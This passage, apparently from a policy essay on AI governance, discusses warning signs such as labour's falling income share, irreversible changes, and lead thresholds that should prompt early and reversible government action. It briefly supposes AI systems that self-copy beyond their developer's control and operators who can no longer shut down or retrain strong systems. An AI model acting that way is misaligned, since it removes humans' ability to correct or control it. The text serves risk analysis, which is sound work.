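Another signpost is people's bargaining power. The Takeoff Tracker, described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, follows direct economic effects, such as labour's share of national income, rather than more speculative leading indicators. A fall in America's labour share from about 60 per cent to below 50 would be hard to dismiss, but by then many workers would already have lost their bargaining power.

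### Reversible and irreversible signals

A government can restore access to a model, a lagging developer can catch up, and a company can publish figures it used to withhold. Other changes are permanent or nearly so. Nobody can recall published weights or a released pathogen. An AI system that copies itself onto computers its developer doesn't control may be impossible to remove. A merged laboratory would be hard to split once its staff, chips and model weights were under one management.

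Some irreversible changes leave the distributed path open. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread to smaller countries and companies publish efficient ways to train models on scattered hardware. This spread undermines plans based on a moratorium. It may help a distributed exit by preventing a monopoly, but it also makes an emergency pause harder to enforce.

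Any of the following would probably mean that it was too late for a distributed exit:

- One developer is more than a year ahead in both AI research and hacking, its lead is still growing, and its rivals have no defences that it can't defeat.
- One power has used AI to disable a rival's AI programme or nuclear deterrent, and nobody could respond.
- The operators of the strongest AI systems can no longer shut them down or retrain them.

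In biology, preparation has to begin before an open-weight model can guide novices through making a pandemic pathogen. Defences installed after that point could still save many lives, but they would not be ready for the first attack.

Governments must act well before these points, since noticing a change and responding to it take time. Suppose the leader progresses twice as fast as its rival, so that its lead, measured in months of the rival's progress, grows by one every month. If officials need three months to notice and another three to respond, they must treat a six-month lead as an alarm to keep it from reaching twelve. This is another reason to set the closing threshold at six months.

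*The Closing Window* recommends acting early for a similar reason: nobody knows exactly where the dangerous thresholds are, and clear signals may come too late. Some early alarms will be false, so the first responses should be reversible. Governments could begin with reporting rules, auditors inside laboratories and stored copies of open-weight models. If a six-month lead turned out to be a measurement error, they could drop a reporting rule the following year, but they could not easily recreate rival laboratories they had merged.
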